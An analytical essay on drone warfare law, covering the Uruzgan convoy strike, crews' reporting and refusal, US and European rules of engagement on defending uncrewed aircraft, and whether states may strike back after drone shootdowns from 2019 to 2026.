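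After that, the captain relied heavily on a Predator crew at Creech Air Force Base in Nevada. He couldn't see the convoy himself. Analysts in Florida, known as screeners, were watching the Predator's video, but they had no direct line to him or his JTAC. They typed their observations to the crew, and the pilot decided what to pass on.

The captain was therefore suspicious before the Predator crew made most of its reports. Over the next three hours, the crew strengthened those suspicions and filtered out evidence against them.

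At 5:36 the screeners reported at least one child near the vehicles, and soon after, two. The sensor operator doubted that anyone would have children out at that hour. The pilot complained that the screeners were quick to report children but not rifles, then told the JTAC about two "possible" children. The screeners' messages, as a sergeant later read them to investigators, had no such qualification, though the sergeant maintained that every sighting before the attack had been only a possible one. These details come from *Under Afghan Skies (3)*, geographer Derek Gregory's essay on Geographical Imaginations, based on the investigation's files. A few minutes later the crew saw what looked like a scuffle, and the pilot, without consulting the screeners, reported a potential use of human shields.

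By about 7:40 the two possible children were being reported as one adolescent. The screeners, who were working from fuzzy pictures, made some of this change themselves. The JTAC replied that a 12- or 13-year-old with a weapon was just as dangerous. The vehicles were in fact carrying several women and as many as four children under six.

The crew treated other ambiguous evidence much the same way. When the passengers got out to pray at dawn, the crew took it as a sign that they were Taliban. Over the morning the crew reported three rifles, and the screeners agreed. When no weapons were visible, the crew assumed the men had hidden them under their clothes or left them in the vehicles, but nobody found any weapons in the wreckage.

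Just before 7 a.m. two F-15E fighters flew over, and the convoy turned west, away from Khod. One screener typed that the convoy seemed to be leaving the area, and then that it was too far from the troops to be flanking them. The crew's coordinator answered that the fighters had probably spooked the drivers. The pilot never passed the screener's assessment to the JTAC. The pilot later told investigators that treating the move as possible flanking was "the most conservative call" because it kept the soldiers safe. This reasoning is understandable for a crew whose job was to protect those soldiers, but it meant treating every doubt as a reason to suspect the people in the vehicles.

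At about 5:40 the captain had asked his headquarters for an "AirTIC", an informal special forces term for getting aircraft overhead before a fight. As the request passed from one headquarters to the next, it became a "TIC", short for "troops in contact", which meant that soldiers were already exchanging fire. The convoy had not fired at anyone, but when two Kiowa helicopters took off at about 6:30, their crews believed that the Taliban were closing in on the special forces team.

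Only one lawyer was involved, and staff at the special operations headquarters in Kandahar didn't call him in until shortly after 8 a.m. He asked how far the vehicles were from the troops, and a sergeant measured 12.8 km. The lawyer saw no hostile act or hostile intent, so he advised against a strike and suggested a show of force instead. He later told investigators that the vehicles had met the definition of an imminent threat all along, which suggests that the definition was elastic. His commander agreed to send other helicopters to stop and search the convoy. A colonel at a higher headquarters had just telephoned to press for a strike, believing that the vehicles were still driving towards Khod, although an arrow on the video feed showed that they weren't.

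None of this reached the captain. The headquarters couldn't easily call him, because his team probably kept its satellite equipment switched off to save the batteries. He had also received new reports. Intercepted radio traffic indicated that two Taliban groups were joining up to attack him, and his checkpoints reported that women and children were leaving nearby villages. He thought the convoy could reach him in 15 to 20 minutes, but the lieutenant leading the Kiowas thought it would need at least two hours.

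The captain approved the attack, and his JTAC cleared the helicopters. The captain had the authority to do this without asking his headquarters. Geographical Imaginations quotes him saying that he would have needed higher approval to go after a named Taliban leader. He told investigators that he had informed Kandahar beforehand, but the logs the investigators received stopped at 6:50. An officer on duty in Kandahar said that headquarters would have stopped the strike if it had known.

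At 8:46 a.m. the Kiowas fired Hellfire missiles at the convoy and destroyed all three vehicles. The Predator, which had one missile left, didn't fire. One of McHale's investigators said the convoy was 15 km from the troops by then, while Holder puts it at 21 km and The Week at 12 miles (about 19 km). By all three accounts, the convoy was farther from the troops than when the AC-130 first saw it.

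Within six minutes someone reported seeing women in the wreckage, and within 25 minutes, children. US investigators counted 15 or 16 dead, all of them men, and 12 wounded, including a woman and three children. Elders from the victims' villages counted 23 dead, including boys aged three and four. The official summary, U.S. Forces Afghanistan's *U.S. releases Uruzgan investigation findings* (2010), put the number of dead at "up to 23".

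McHale called the Predator crew's reporting "inaccurate and unprofessional", according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. report faults drone crew, command posts in Afghan civilian deaths* (2010). He also blamed the headquarters, which had the means to work out that the convoy was no threat and failed to tell the captain. He found that the captain had no clear idea who was in the vehicles or where they were going. McHale was surprised to learn that a civilian contractor was supervising the screeners, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Civilian contractors playing key roles in U.S. drone operations* (2011).

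Holder explains the strike differently. The rules required a hostile target, so the crew looked for weapons, adult men and tactical movement that would make the convoy count as one. Nobody seriously asked whether the people in the convoy might just be travellers. In Holder's view, following the rules became a way to justify a strike the crew already wanted. This fits the transcript well, especially the comments about what a good target the trucks would make. But it is one case, as Holder acknowledges, and the captain feared encirclement partly because of intercepts that had nothing to do with the crew. A crew that reported every doubt might still have failed to change his mind, but it would at least have given him a reason to wait, which he had been willing to do for hours.

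### What a pilot can refuse

After a crew is cleared to fire, the pilot still has to decide whether to do so. Drake wrote that in the US Air Force the pilot is solely responsible for the lawful use of force during the flight, even though someone else has approved the target. A pilot who can see that an attack would be plainly illegal, such as one on a family or a wounded man surrendering, has a duty to refuse. The decision is harder when the attack is probably lawful but the pilot has doubts.

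The Conversation's *Killing with drones is not easy* describes an RAF Reaper crew that had permission to kill a Taliban fighter in Afghanistan. More than one intelligence source had identified him, the crew had watched him at length, and the strike had legal approval. Just before release, the sensor operator thought someone else had briefly appeared at the edge of the picture. The pilot had seen nothing. The rules still allowed the crew to fire, and the pilot controlled the trigger, but the sensor operator's doubt was enough to delay the attack while they discussed it.

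A drone pilot can refuse to take part in a strike, but that may only delay it. Replacing a pilot in mid-flight is nearly impossible in a fighter but easy in a ground control station, where another crew can walk in. In 2006 a British pilot flying an American Predator over Afghanistan hesitated to attack, apparently because of the British rules of engagement. The American mission commander, Matt Martin, sent in an American crew, which took over and fired. Martin told the story in his autobiography, and a campaigner repeated it in Drone Wars UK's *Interview of Air Marshall Greg Bagwell*.

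Other people in the chain can refuse too. The JTAC at Uruzgan told investigators that he would not have cleared the helicopters to attack a named Taliban leader without approval from higher command, even if the captain had ordered it. He did clear them to attack the convoy because he accepted that it was an imminent threat.

### FPV teams in Ukraine

An FPV team in Ukraine works with a much shorter chain. The team typically has a pilot, a navigator who follows the map and talks to the command post, and someone who prepares the drones and their explosives. A separate team usually finds the target with a small reconnaissance drone. Its live video goes to the command post, where an officer picks the target and assigns it to a team within range. Practice varies between units, and some pilots hunt on their own within an area a commander has given them.

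The command post can often watch the attack through the reconnaissance drone, which stays overhead while the FPV drone dives. That gives the officer a wider view than the pilot's and a chance to call off the attack by radio. But an FPV drone's battery lasts only minutes, so the drone can't circle while a lawyer reviews the video. Radio-controlled drones also tend to lose their video close to the ground, in the last moments of the dive. Many teams now use drones that trail a fibre-optic cable, which keeps the picture clear until impact.

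In those last seconds, the pilot usually decides alone which part of a vehicle to hit, whether to follow a soldier who runs, or whether to turn away because the figure on the screen looks like a civilian or is trying to surrender. A Reaper pilot who holds fire keeps the missile and can try again, but an FPV pilot who breaks off may have too little battery left to bring the drone home, which is a practical reason to hit something with it. Ukraine's government adds another incentive. Under a scheme it expanded in 2025, units earn points for hits they can prove on video and exchange them for new drones and other equipment. The recordings also let commanders check afterwards what a pilot chose to hit.

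## Do the rules let a crew use lethal force to protect an empty aircraft?

American rules of engagement probably let a crew kill to protect an empty drone in some circumstances, though the public text doesn't address this directly. Under those rules, force that stops a US military mission is a hostile act, and shooting down a surveillance drone stops its mission. In *The Problematic Nexus*, John Klein, a US Navy officer, argued the opposite, because self-defence protects people and a drone has nobody on board. European crews generally have less freedom than American ones. In open war the disagreement hardly matters, because a crew may attack an enemy missile battery whether or not it threatens the drone.

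### The American rules

The Standing Rules of Engagement apply to US forces outside US territory in peace and war, and commanders can add further rules for a particular mission. The latest known version dates from June 2005, and much of it is secret. *Rules of Engagement*, a 2020 handbook chapter for US military lawyers, describes it as still current. Three years later, the Department of Defense (2023) released a redacted 140-page copy of the same version in response to a freedom-of-information request. A secret version may have replaced it by now.

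Unit self-defence gives commanders both the right and the obligation to defend their unit and other US forces nearby. Each service member has a right to individual self-defence, but a commander can restrict it for people acting as part of a unit. National self-defence covers the United States, its forces and, in certain circumstances, American citizens, their property and US commercial assets. Collective self-defence covers foreign forces, foreign citizens and their property, and only the President or the defence secretary can authorise it.

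The right to use force always depends on a hostile act or hostile intent. A hostile act is an attack or other use of force against the United States, its forces, or other people or property that the authorities have designated. Force that directly stops or hinders US forces in carrying out their mission or duties is also a hostile act. Hostile intent is the threat of imminent force against any of these people or property, or against the United States itself, or the threat of force to impede the mission.

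Under the rules, anyone from a private to a general may judge whether an attack is imminent, using the facts known at the time, and "imminent does not necessarily mean immediate or instantaneous". This helps explain how the captain at Uruzgan could treat vehicles many kilometres away as an imminent threat.

The rules also limit the response. If there is time, forces should warn the attacker and offer a chance to withdraw. They may use more force than the attacker did, so a crew could answer rifle fire with a missile, but they may use only as much as they need to end the threat, and only while it lasts. If a gunman drops the rifle and runs, self-defence no longer justifies shooting, though the crew may pursue a gunman who is still a threat.

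### Klein's argument

Klein probably wrote at about the time of the Predator's fight with the Iraqi MiG, since the latest sources in the paper date from December 2002. Klein argued that the "self" in unit self-defence means a person or persons, not equipment. An unmanned aircraft would therefore have no inherent right of self-defence, and its crew couldn't shoot back merely because someone was shooting at it. Klein acknowledged that this was open to debate.

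Two examples show the difference it would make. In the first, an unknown missile site tracks a crewed aircraft with its radar in peacetime. The pilot may attack the site before it fires, because tracking the aircraft shows hostile intent. In the second, the pilot has no warning before the site launches a missile. The launch is a hostile act, so the pilot may again attack the site. If the aircraft were a drone, its crew could not attack the site in either case, because no person would be in physical danger.

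Klein allowed two exceptions. A drone with strategic importance, such as one that could attack and collect signals for long periods in all weather, might one day count as a national asset, and the rules on national self-defence would then cover it. Commanders could also list a drone as "mission essential equipment" in the extra rules for an operation, which would let friendly troops use force to protect it. Klein recommended this listing for all armed drones until manufacturers could produce them in large numbers.

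Under the second exception, the right to shoot back depends on how hard the aircraft is to replace. There would be a good case for designating Reapers, which are now scarce and out of production, but almost no case for designating a cheap drone built for swarms.

Klein also wanted drones to fly lower than crewed aircraft so that drone crews could identify targets more reliably. Flying lower would expose the drones to more ground fire, while their crews would have less right to shoot back.

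### Does the text support Klein?

The argument fits poorly with the 2005 rules, which replaced the version in force when Klein was writing. A missile that destroys a Reaper directly impedes its mission, so launching the missile is a hostile act under the rules' definition, even if the aircraft itself doesn't count as "US forces". The definition also doesn't require anyone to be in danger.

The same document has separate rules for guards at US bases and for troops helping civil authorities inside the United States. Under those rules, deadly force in self-defence requires an imminent threat of death or serious injury to US forces. The rules for operations abroad have no such requirement. The omission looks deliberate, because the drafters did limit deadly force in self-defence to threats against people in the other rules.

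Klein could reply that a hostile act determines when a commander may use force in self-defence, not what the commander may defend. Property appears in the definitions of national and collective self-defence but not in the definition of unit self-defence. Unit self-defence is also an obligation, and it would be odd to oblige a commander to kill people for the sake of an aircraft. (The commander could perhaps meet the obligation by ordering the crew to fly away.)

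Satellites are a harder problem for Klein. They have nobody on board either, yet the rules on space operations refer to "the right to use force to respond in self-defense" when someone threatens one. The same passage gives priority to local, temporary and reversible measures, and it assigns the protection of satellites to Strategic Command, one of the highest military headquarters. Any commander in control of a satellite may move it or switch it off. So the American rules extend self-defence to empty machines, but with more caution than they require for people. Klein could still answer that satellites are obvious national assets and fall under the first exception.

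Defending nearby forces raises another difficulty. Nobody doubts that a Reaper crew may shoot to save American soldiers below, and Klein's reading allows it because the soldiers are people. But the rules cover other US forces "in the vicinity", and if the crew is in Nevada, only the aircraft is near the soldiers. If the unit is considered to be wherever its aircraft is, it is harder to argue that the aircraft is not part of the unit. This difficulty disappears if the crew is acting on the authority of the soldiers' own commander, as it usually is.

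The Air Force's decision to put Stingers on Predators in 2002 also suggests that somebody disagreed with Klein. Rushing those missiles into service would have made little sense if the crews had no authority to use them. But that authority may have come from special rules for the no-fly zones, and those rules are not public.

On balance, the public text supports treating a drone as something US forces may defend. But the secret parts could support the opposite view, and a commander could adopt Klein's reading without contradicting the public text.

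### One radar, four situations

Herb Lin, a Stanford researcher on security policy, compared armed drones with crewed aircraft in *Drones and the Standing Rules of Engagement Regarding Self-Defense* (2016). If a fire-control radar, the kind that guides anti-aircraft weapons, illuminates a crewed aircraft, the pilot may have the right to destroy the radar with a missile that homes in on its signals. Lin asked whether the operator of an armed drone would have the same authority. He had no opinion on the right answer, but thought it would depend on the circumstances and expected that someone would have to interpret the rules or rewrite them.

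The released rules don't settle this question. They contain a list of actions by ground-based air defences that may show hostile intent, but every item is blank. The section on air operations mentions drones, but as possible targets. A commander should consider whether an approaching object is an unmanned aircraft before shooting at it in self-defence.

Suppose an American Reaper is patrolling over a country with that country's permission. Across the border, 8 km away, a missile battery switches on its fire-control radar and tracks the Reaper. The battery has not fired, but a warning receiver alerts the crew. The Reaper is carrying Hellfire missiles, and the crew has a clear view of the radar vehicle and the soldiers operating it.

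| Situation | What the crew would rely on | May it attack the radar? |
|---|---|---|
| Peacetime patrol with no special orders | Unit self-defence | Not on Klein's reading; arguably on the 2005 text |
| The Reaper is designated mission-essential | The designation and the battery's hostile intent | Yes, if an attack is imminent and the crew uses no more force than it needs |
| An American helicopter is flying nearby | Defence of other US forces in the vicinity | Yes, if the battery threatens the helicopter |
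| Open war, with the battery's army declared hostile | The battery's membership of that army | Yes, and the crew need not wait for the radar |

On the peacetime patrol, the crew has to guess what the radar operators intend. They may be about to fire, or they may be identifying the aircraft, practising, or trying to scare it off. A crew with only a machine at stake would naturally wait to find out, but then its shot would come too late to protect the aircraft. On the same round figures as before, a Hellfire takes 25 seconds to reach the battery, while the battery's missile takes 10 seconds to reach the Reaper. The crew therefore has to fire at least 15 seconds before the battery does if the Hellfire is to hit the radar before the enemy missile arrives.

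So to save the drone, the crew nearly always has to shoot before any hostile act, based only on signs of hostile intent. If the crew misreads those signs, it kills soldiers who were not going to fire and may start a war. The crew could turn the drone away instead. TWZ doubts that the rules would let a Reaper crew shoot first outside open war. That seems a reasonable prediction, even if the text of the rules arguably allows it.

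Designating the Reaper as mission-essential removes Klein's objection, since the rules on hostile intent cover designated property. The crew still has to judge whether an attack is imminent and, if it has the time and means, should warn the battery. The designation is only an American order, so an attack that international law forbids remains unlawful. A separate question is whether a threat to a drone entitles the United States to use force against another state at all, which depends on what "armed attack" means in the UN Charter.

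The helicopter changes the case more than the designation does, because the people aboard could die and the crew may fire to protect them under any reading of the rules. But the radar is tracking the Reaper, so the crew needs some reason to think the helicopter is in danger too, such as that it is within the battery's range and flying towards the battery. The public text doesn't define "vicinity". If the helicopter belongs to an ally, the crew also needs to know that the President or the defence secretary has authorised collective self-defence for that ally's forces.

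In open war, the crew doesn't need to rely on self-defence, so nobody has to decide whether a drone has that right. *Rules of Engagement* explains that once the proper authority has declared a force hostile, the basis for attacking it "shifts from conduct to status". The crew may attack the battery because it belongs to the enemy army, even if its radar is off and its soldiers are asleep. The crew may not attack soldiers who are surrendering or who are out of action through wounds or sickness. It must still identify the target, take precautions to protect civilians, and get approval from whoever holds engagement authority.

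A declaration covers only the force it names, so the problem can return in the middle of a war. When Russian fighters followed American Reapers over Syria, the United States was at war with Islamic State, not with Russia. The first row of the table would therefore have applied to a crew threatened by one of those fighters. It also applies when a villager who belongs to no armed group fires at a drone, and the crew has to judge the villager by what he or she is doing.

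### Property and the law at home

American rules allow troops to kill to protect some kinds of property, mostly because its loss could endanger people. Guards at a US base may use deadly force to stop the theft of "inherently dangerous" property, meaning things that would create an imminent threat of death or serious injury in the wrong hands. Examples include portable missiles and explosives, and the commander on the spot can add others. A guard could therefore shoot a thief taking a Hellfire missile from a parked Reaper, regardless of the missile's price.

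The rules are broader at sea. Foreign forces commit a hostile act if they use force to disrupt the recovery of US government property that is vital to national security or that the authorities have otherwise specified. American forces may respond with whatever proportionate measures they need to stop them. A crashed drone carrying secret equipment could qualify as such property, and the wreck would then have clearer protection than the drone had in flight.

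Other countries often treat the defence of equipment separately from self-defence. The *Sanremo Handbook on Rules of Engagement* (Cole, Drew and colleagues, 2009) is a non-binding list of possible rules that any country can draw on to write its own. Its four drafters came from the British, Canadian, Australian and American armed forces. The US Naval War College later published the *Newport Rules of Engagement Handbook* for the same purpose.

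In the Sanremo menu, rules 10 to 13 cover self-defence and the protection of other people. A separate group covers property, with rule 40 on property in general and rule 41 on "vital/mission essential/specified property". A government that wants to let its drone crews kill to protect their aircraft can choose a rule from this group and name the aircraft in it.

The separation matters when a government doesn't choose a rule on property. American commanders may use any lawful weapon or tactic for their mission unless someone has restricted it. Under the approach Cole and colleagues describe, commanders must instead assume that, beyond individual and unit self-defence, they have no authority for an action their orders don't mention. A crew without a property rule would then have to argue that the drone is part of its unit. It would also have to show that alternatives to force had failed, were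 unavailable or would not be enough, which is often difficult if it can fly the drone away.

Even a suitable rule on protecting property may be of little use if the government lets only a senior commander activate it, case by case, because a crew with a missile ten seconds away has no time to ask for approval.

National law can further restrict the use of lethal force. According to the handbook, some countries limit its use in defense of property, or even in defense of other people. The handbook reports broad agreement only that soldiers may kill someone who poses an imminent threat to life.

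The narrower approach is typical of Europe. *When Looks Could Kill* (Gaston, 2017) compared how American, British, French and German forces understood self-defence in Afghanistan, drawing on more than 75 interviews with soldiers, military lawyers and observers. Most European countries base a soldier's right of self-defence on domestic law, the same law that would apply to a civilian who shot an intruder. European soldiers who were unsure of the law's limits often held back for fear of prosecution at home.

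A French commander gave Gaston the example of a shepherd with a telephone who is clearly reporting the position of a convoy as it leaves a base. The commander called this a hostile act but would not have ordered anyone to shoot, and thought that many of the other international forces in Afghanistan would have shot. If European soldiers hesitate to shoot someone helping to set up an attack on a convoy full of people, a European drone crew would have a hard time justifying a killing to save an empty aircraft.

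European governments can fill the gap by issuing rules on hostile acts and hostile intent, which some of them treat as permission to carry out a mission rather than as self-defence. In Afghanistan, though, political or tactical restrictions often made those rules unavailable. One British soldier told Gaston that the narrow approach meant "a much higher risk of guys going home in bodybags". That objection is serious when soldiers are in danger, but it doesn't apply when only a drone is under fire.

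### More strikes in the name of self-defence

Gaston found more broadly that self-defence had grown from a narrow exception into one of the main justifications for using force. It originally ensured that soldiers could protect themselves from an immediate threat, whatever other restrictions applied. In Afghanistan, where a fighter could look like a farmer and a telephone could set off a bomb, soldiers came to rely on it for less obvious threats. The law of armed conflict has no provision on soldiers' self-defence, so no agreed standard prevented this broader use.

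Some of the results are hard to defend. A British journalist on patrol with American soldiers in Helmand saw them shoot a man who was crossing a river with a yellow plastic container, which insurgents used for bombs but villagers also used for water. The man had no weapon or bomb-making materials. According to the journalist, the soldiers then asked permission to shoot whoever came to collect the body, and their superiors refused.

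The US Army's Center for Army Lessons Learned found that the vast majority of civilian casualties in Afghanistan occurred in self-defence situations. Human Rights Watch found that the airstrikes that harmed the most civilians were those justified by "troops in contact", the label mistakenly given to the request for help at Uruzgan. These findings don't prove that broader rules cause more deaths. Most international soldiers who fired a weapon in Afghanistan did so after an ambush or a bomb, or when they feared a suicide attack, so most casualties would occur in self-defence situations under almost any rules. Stronger evidence comes from one investigator, who singled out the American use of self-defence and hostile intent as "one of the main drivers" of civilian casualties in 2011 and 2012. Gaston also reported that forces learned from experience and curbed some of the broadest interpretations.

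The American approach has had its largest effect outside recognised battlefields. US forces have the right of self-defence wherever they operate, and the government can extend it to the partners they work with. If an armed group threatens American advisers or the local troops they are helping, commanders can treat a strike on the group as self-defence, even where they have no general permission to attack it. Gaston found that the United States had justified significant strikes in Syria and Somalia this way, and warned that the practice could make it easier to resort to force.

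If an empty aircraft counts as US forces, the same reasoning would apply wherever the United States flies a drone. A government has some reason to hesitate before sending advisers to a new country, because they would be at risk. That reason doesn't apply to a Reaper, which has nobody on board, but its crew would still have grounds to shoot anyone who aimed a weapon at it. Klein's reading would prevent this by allowing the crew to use lethal force in the drone's defence only if somebody in authority had decided beforehand that protecting the aircraft justified killing.

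## May a state strike back when its drone is shot down?

Under the International Court of Justice's reading of the UN Charter, a state probably may not strike another country merely for shooting down one of its drones. The United States instead reads the Charter to mean that any unlawful use of force can justify a forcible response. In May 2026, US fighters bombed Iranian air defences and a drone control station, partly in response to the loss of a single drone.

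Whether a state may strike back depends on the law on resorting to force. The American rules on unit self-defence can't settle the question, because they are one government's orders and don't bind other states.

### What counts as an armed attack

Article 2(4) of the UN Charter bans the use of force. Article 51 recognises a right of self-defence, which depends on an armed attack, as the Carnegie Endowment (2026), a research institute in Washington, points out. The Charter doesn't define "armed attack", but because Article 2(4) uses the word "force" instead, most lawyers think some uses of force are unlawful yet too minor to justify force in return.

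The International Court of Justice defined "armed attack" narrowly in its *Case Concerning Military and Paramilitary Activities in and against Nicaragua* (1986), which dealt with American support for rebels fighting Nicaragua's government. It reserved the term for "the most grave forms of the use of force", judged by their scale and effects, and held that a "mere frontier incident" does not qualify. A state that suffers a lesser use of force may protest, impose sanctions or demand compensation, but it may not shoot back.

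In the Oil Platforms case, the International Court of Justice (2003) applied this test to a dispute between Iran and the United States. In October 1987 a missile hit the Sea Isle City, a Kuwaiti tanker sailing under the US flag, and injured six of its crew. Three days later US forces attacked Iranian oil platforms. In April 1988 a mine damaged a US warship and injured ten sailors. Four days later US forces attacked more platforms.

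The court rejected the American claim of self-defence both times. The United States had to prove that Iran had fired the missile, and it couldn't. The judges found the American satellite pictures unclear and gave no weight to a Kuwaiti officer who testified, ten years later, to seeing a missile pass overhead. The American list of incidents up to October 1987 also included mines and shots at US helicopters. Even if Iran was behind all of them, the judges did not think they added up to an armed attack. But the court did not rule out that mining a single military vessel might be enough.

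Michael Schmitt, an American law professor, wrote in Just Security, an online law journal, that lawyers often treat this remark about the warship as marking the lower limit of an armed attack. He placed an attack on an uncrewed drone well below that limit because it puts no lives at risk.

### The American view and its critics

The United States objects that the threshold rewards small attacks. William Taft, then the State Department's legal adviser, argued in 2004 that a hostile state could make repeated minor attacks without fear of a forcible response, and that the eventual response would be much larger. In Taft's view, the gravity of an attack affects how much force the victim may use, but not whether it may use force. A later legal adviser, Harold Koh, repeated the position in 2012. William Biggerstaff, an American officer who teaches law at the US Naval War College, quotes both in the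 Lieber Institute's *The U.S. Turkish Drone Shootdown Over Syria and the Jus Ad Bellum* (2023).

Both advisers also spoke of "deadly force", an awkward term for a missile strike on an unmanned aircraft. In *Iran Shoots Down a U.S. Drone*, Deeks and Anderson (2019) noted that such an attack could not have killed anyone. They knew of no earlier authority on whether it could justify self-defence, but expected the US government to decide that it could.

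Adil Haque, another law professor, thinks this leads to absurd results. In Just Security's *U.S. Legal Defense of the Soleimani Strike at the United Nations*, he argued that if shooting at a drone is an armed attack, the state that owns the drone may use as much force as it needs to defend it, perhaps even lethal strikes on command centres deep inside the other country. The requirement of necessity would rule out some of those strikes, since the state can often fly the drone away. It is less clear that necessity requires a state to stop flying drones where it has a right to fly them.

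Helal's *The Global Hawk Incident* describes two intermediate positions. Bruno Simma, a judge in the Oil Platforms case, would have allowed proportionate forcible countermeasures against lesser uses of force. The scholar Yoram Dinstein would allow "on-the-spot" defence, but only while the attack is under way. Dinstein's version would rarely help a drone's owner, because a guided missile can destroy the aircraft within seconds. Helal thinks neither position reflects current law, and defends the threshold because it stops small clashes from growing into wars.

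### When the danger has passed

Even on the American view, a state may use force in self-defence only if that force is necessary and proportionate. Necessity means that no reasonable alternative, such as diplomacy or sanctions, would end the danger. Necessity also requires that the attack be under way, imminent or part of a continuing pattern of attacks.

Once a drone has been shot down, the attack on it is over, so its owner needs good evidence that more attacks are coming to justify striking back. Without that evidence, a strike is a reprisal, meaning force used to punish a past attack or teach the attacker a lesson. International law prohibits reprisals even when the original attack was illegal.

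Suppose a missile battery shoots down a drone and five minutes later starts tracking a second aircraft. Striking the battery at that moment could count as self-defence, at least on the American view. A strike the next morning on a barracks that had nothing to do with the shootdown looks like a reprisal. The hardest case is a strike the next morning on the same battery. The drone's owner can cite the battery's past conduct, but Haque would answer that imminence must be judged afresh after each completed attack, so one past attack, or several, doesn't show that another is imminent.

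Because proportionality in self-defence depends on what it takes to stop the attacks, it may allow more force than the attacker used, or less.

### The Global Hawk, June 2019

On 20 June 2019 Iran shot down an American Global Hawk, an unarmed surveillance drone worth about $220 million, near the Strait of Hormuz. Iran's *Letter dated 20 June 2019 from the Permanent Representative* (2019) told the UN that the drone had switched off its identification equipment, ignored repeated radio warnings and entered Iranian airspace, and gave coordinates and a time, 4:05 a.m. The United States insisted that the drone had been in international airspace, and the two governments have never agreed. As recently as November 2026, Press TV's *Iranian air defense destroys US MQ-9 Reaper drone over Qeshm Island* (2026), from Iran's state broadcaster, asserted that radar data had confirmed the Iranian version.

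The case depends mostly on where the drone was. If it was in Iranian airspace, Deeks and Anderson thought Iran could lawfully shoot it down, at least after trying to warn its operators, and the United States would have nothing to defend itself against. Israel and India have both shot down drones that entered their airspace, and Japan adopted a policy in 2013 of shooting down those that ignore warnings.

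Iran's own legal argument was odd, though, because it invoked Article 51 and so treated an unarmed aircraft taking pictures as an armed attack. In the Oil Platforms case Iran had argued for a narrow definition of "armed attack", as Rebecca Ingber and Haque pointed out in Just Security's *Iran's Shifting Views on Self-Defense and 'Intraterritorial' Force*. They thought Iran didn't need Article 51, because the Charter mainly restrains states from using force outside their own borders. By invoking it, Iran had moved towards the American position, under which almost any incident can justify force.

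The United States planned strikes on Iranian radars and missile batteries, but President Trump called them off. He tweeted that they would have killed 150 people, which was not proportionate to shooting down an unmanned drone. Schmitt replied that this was the wrong legal test. Self-defence depended on whether the strikes were needed to stop further Iranian attacks, and Schmitt saw little public evidence that Iran was planning any. Under the law of armed conflict, only the civilians among the 150 would have counted towards proportionality, and nobody outside the government knew how many there were. Schmitt concluded that the planned strikes looked like retaliation. Trump was therefore probably right in law to cancel them, though not for the reason he gave.

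In January 2020 the United States killed the Iranian general Qassem Soleimani in Iraq. In its *Letter dated 8 January 2020 from the Permanent Representative* (2020), it justified the killing as a response to an "escalating series of armed attacks". It listed the June 2019 shootdown of its drone as one of them, though it had not launched a strike over the shootdown at the time. Iran rejected the claim in a letter of its own (2020).

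### Two incidents in 2023

On 14 March 2023 a Russian fighter collided with an American Reaper over the Black Sea, and the Reaper's crew had to bring it down in the water. Russia denied that the two aircraft had touched. The United States protested but did not strike back.

It isn't clear that the Russian pilot meant to hit the drone. Dinstein holds that an armed attack must be deliberate, while Taft argued that a state may also defend itself against indiscriminate force. Schmitt, quoted by Biggerstaff, thought the pilot had apparently been reckless. That made it arguable, though far from certain, that the collision was a use of force. Even if it was an armed attack, it ended once the Reaper was in the sea, so a strike on a Russian airfield would have needed evidence of further attacks. Russia's nuclear weapons presumably mattered more to the US government than these legal questions.

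In October 2023 the United States was the state that shot down a drone. Turkish drones had bombed Kurdish forces in northern Syria, inside a zone the US military had declared restricted, and American soldiers nearby took shelter in bunkers. The drones left, but one armed drone came back and flew towards the Americans. US officers called the Turkish military about a dozen times and warned that they would act in self-defence. When the drone came within about 550 yards (500 metres) of the troops, an F-16 shot it down.

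Biggerstaff considered the shootdown lawful. A drone strike could have killed the soldiers, so it might have counted as an armed attack even on the court's test, and at that range there was no time for another telephone call. The F-16 destroyed only the drone, which made the response easy to defend as proportionate. The Pentagon later said it had no sign that Turkey had meant to target Americans, but the officers had to decide on what they knew at the time.

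Turkey did not respond with force, and the Pentagon called the incident regrettable. Destroying another state's military aircraft is a use of force, and under the American doctrine any unlawful use of force can justify self-defence. If the officers had been wrong to shoot down the drone, Turkey could have used that doctrine to claim a right of self-defence against the United States, a NATO ally, even though nobody was on board. It would still have had to show that force was necessary.

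### The strikes of May 2026

The most recent case happened during the Iran war ceasefire that had begun on 8 April. According to US Central Command's statement *U.S. Defends, Disables Threats in Response to Iranian Aggression* (2026), American forces carried out "self-defense strikes" at Goruk and on the island of Qeshm on 30 and 31 May. They were responding to Iranian actions that "included" shooting down an MQ-1 drone over international waters. Fighter aircraft destroyed air defences, a ground control station and two one-way attack drones that, the statement said, threatened passing ships.

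Central Command wouldn't tell journalists which kind of MQ-1 it had lost. Trevithick and Altman (2026), in *Is The U.S. Flying MQ-1 Predator Drones Again?*, thought it was more likely an Army MQ-1C Gray Eagle than a Predator. Gray Eagles were in the region, and in April the Air Force had published photographs of them wrongly captioned as Predators. Iran released a video of the shootdown, but it is too blurred to show which type it was.

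Iran's Revolutionary Guards said the drone had entered Iran's territorial waters and "attempted to carry out a hostile operation", according to Dawn's *IRGC says it downed a US drone that entered Iranian territory* (2026). Aaj TV's *Iran says it shot down US drone over Persian Gulf* reported a slightly different claim, that Iranian missiles had hit the drone before it could do anything hostile.

The Saturday strikes may have followed the shootdown, even though the Tribune's *IRGC claims downing of US MQ-1 drone in Iranian airspace* put the shootdown in the early hours of Sunday. Central Command's headquarters in Florida is seven and a half hours behind Iran, so both events may have fallen on Saturday evening there.

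The Guards said the Americans had hit a telecommunications tower. Central Command reported no American casualties, and Michigan Public's *U.S. bombs Iranian military sites, then downs missiles Tehran fired at troops* (2026) mentioned no Iranian ones. But a week earlier, Iran had reported four naval personnel killed in a clash in which it fired missiles at crewed American aircraft, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *US Hits Iranian Boats, Missile Sites; Iran Claims Drone Shootdown*.

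The choice of targets is the one clear strength of the self-defence claim, because air defences can shoot at the next aircraft and attack drones can hit ships. The legal basis is weaker. If the dispute reached a court, the United States would have to prove where its drone had been, and Central Command's statement gave no coordinates. The threat to shipping is in one way a better reason than the loss of a drone, because ships have crews. But a state may defend another country's ships only if that country asks for help, and the statement didn't say whose ships were in danger.

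The US government makes a broader argument that would avoid these problems. The State Department's *Operation Epic Fury and International Law* (2026), a legal memo from April, maintains that the United States and Iran have been in a continuous armed conflict since at least June 2025. In such a conflict, it argues, a state doesn't need a new justification for each strike. If that is right, US forces could bomb the air defences whether or not Iran had shot down a drone. The memo bases this rule on a 2016 speech about armed groups, and adds that the principle "applies equally" to states.

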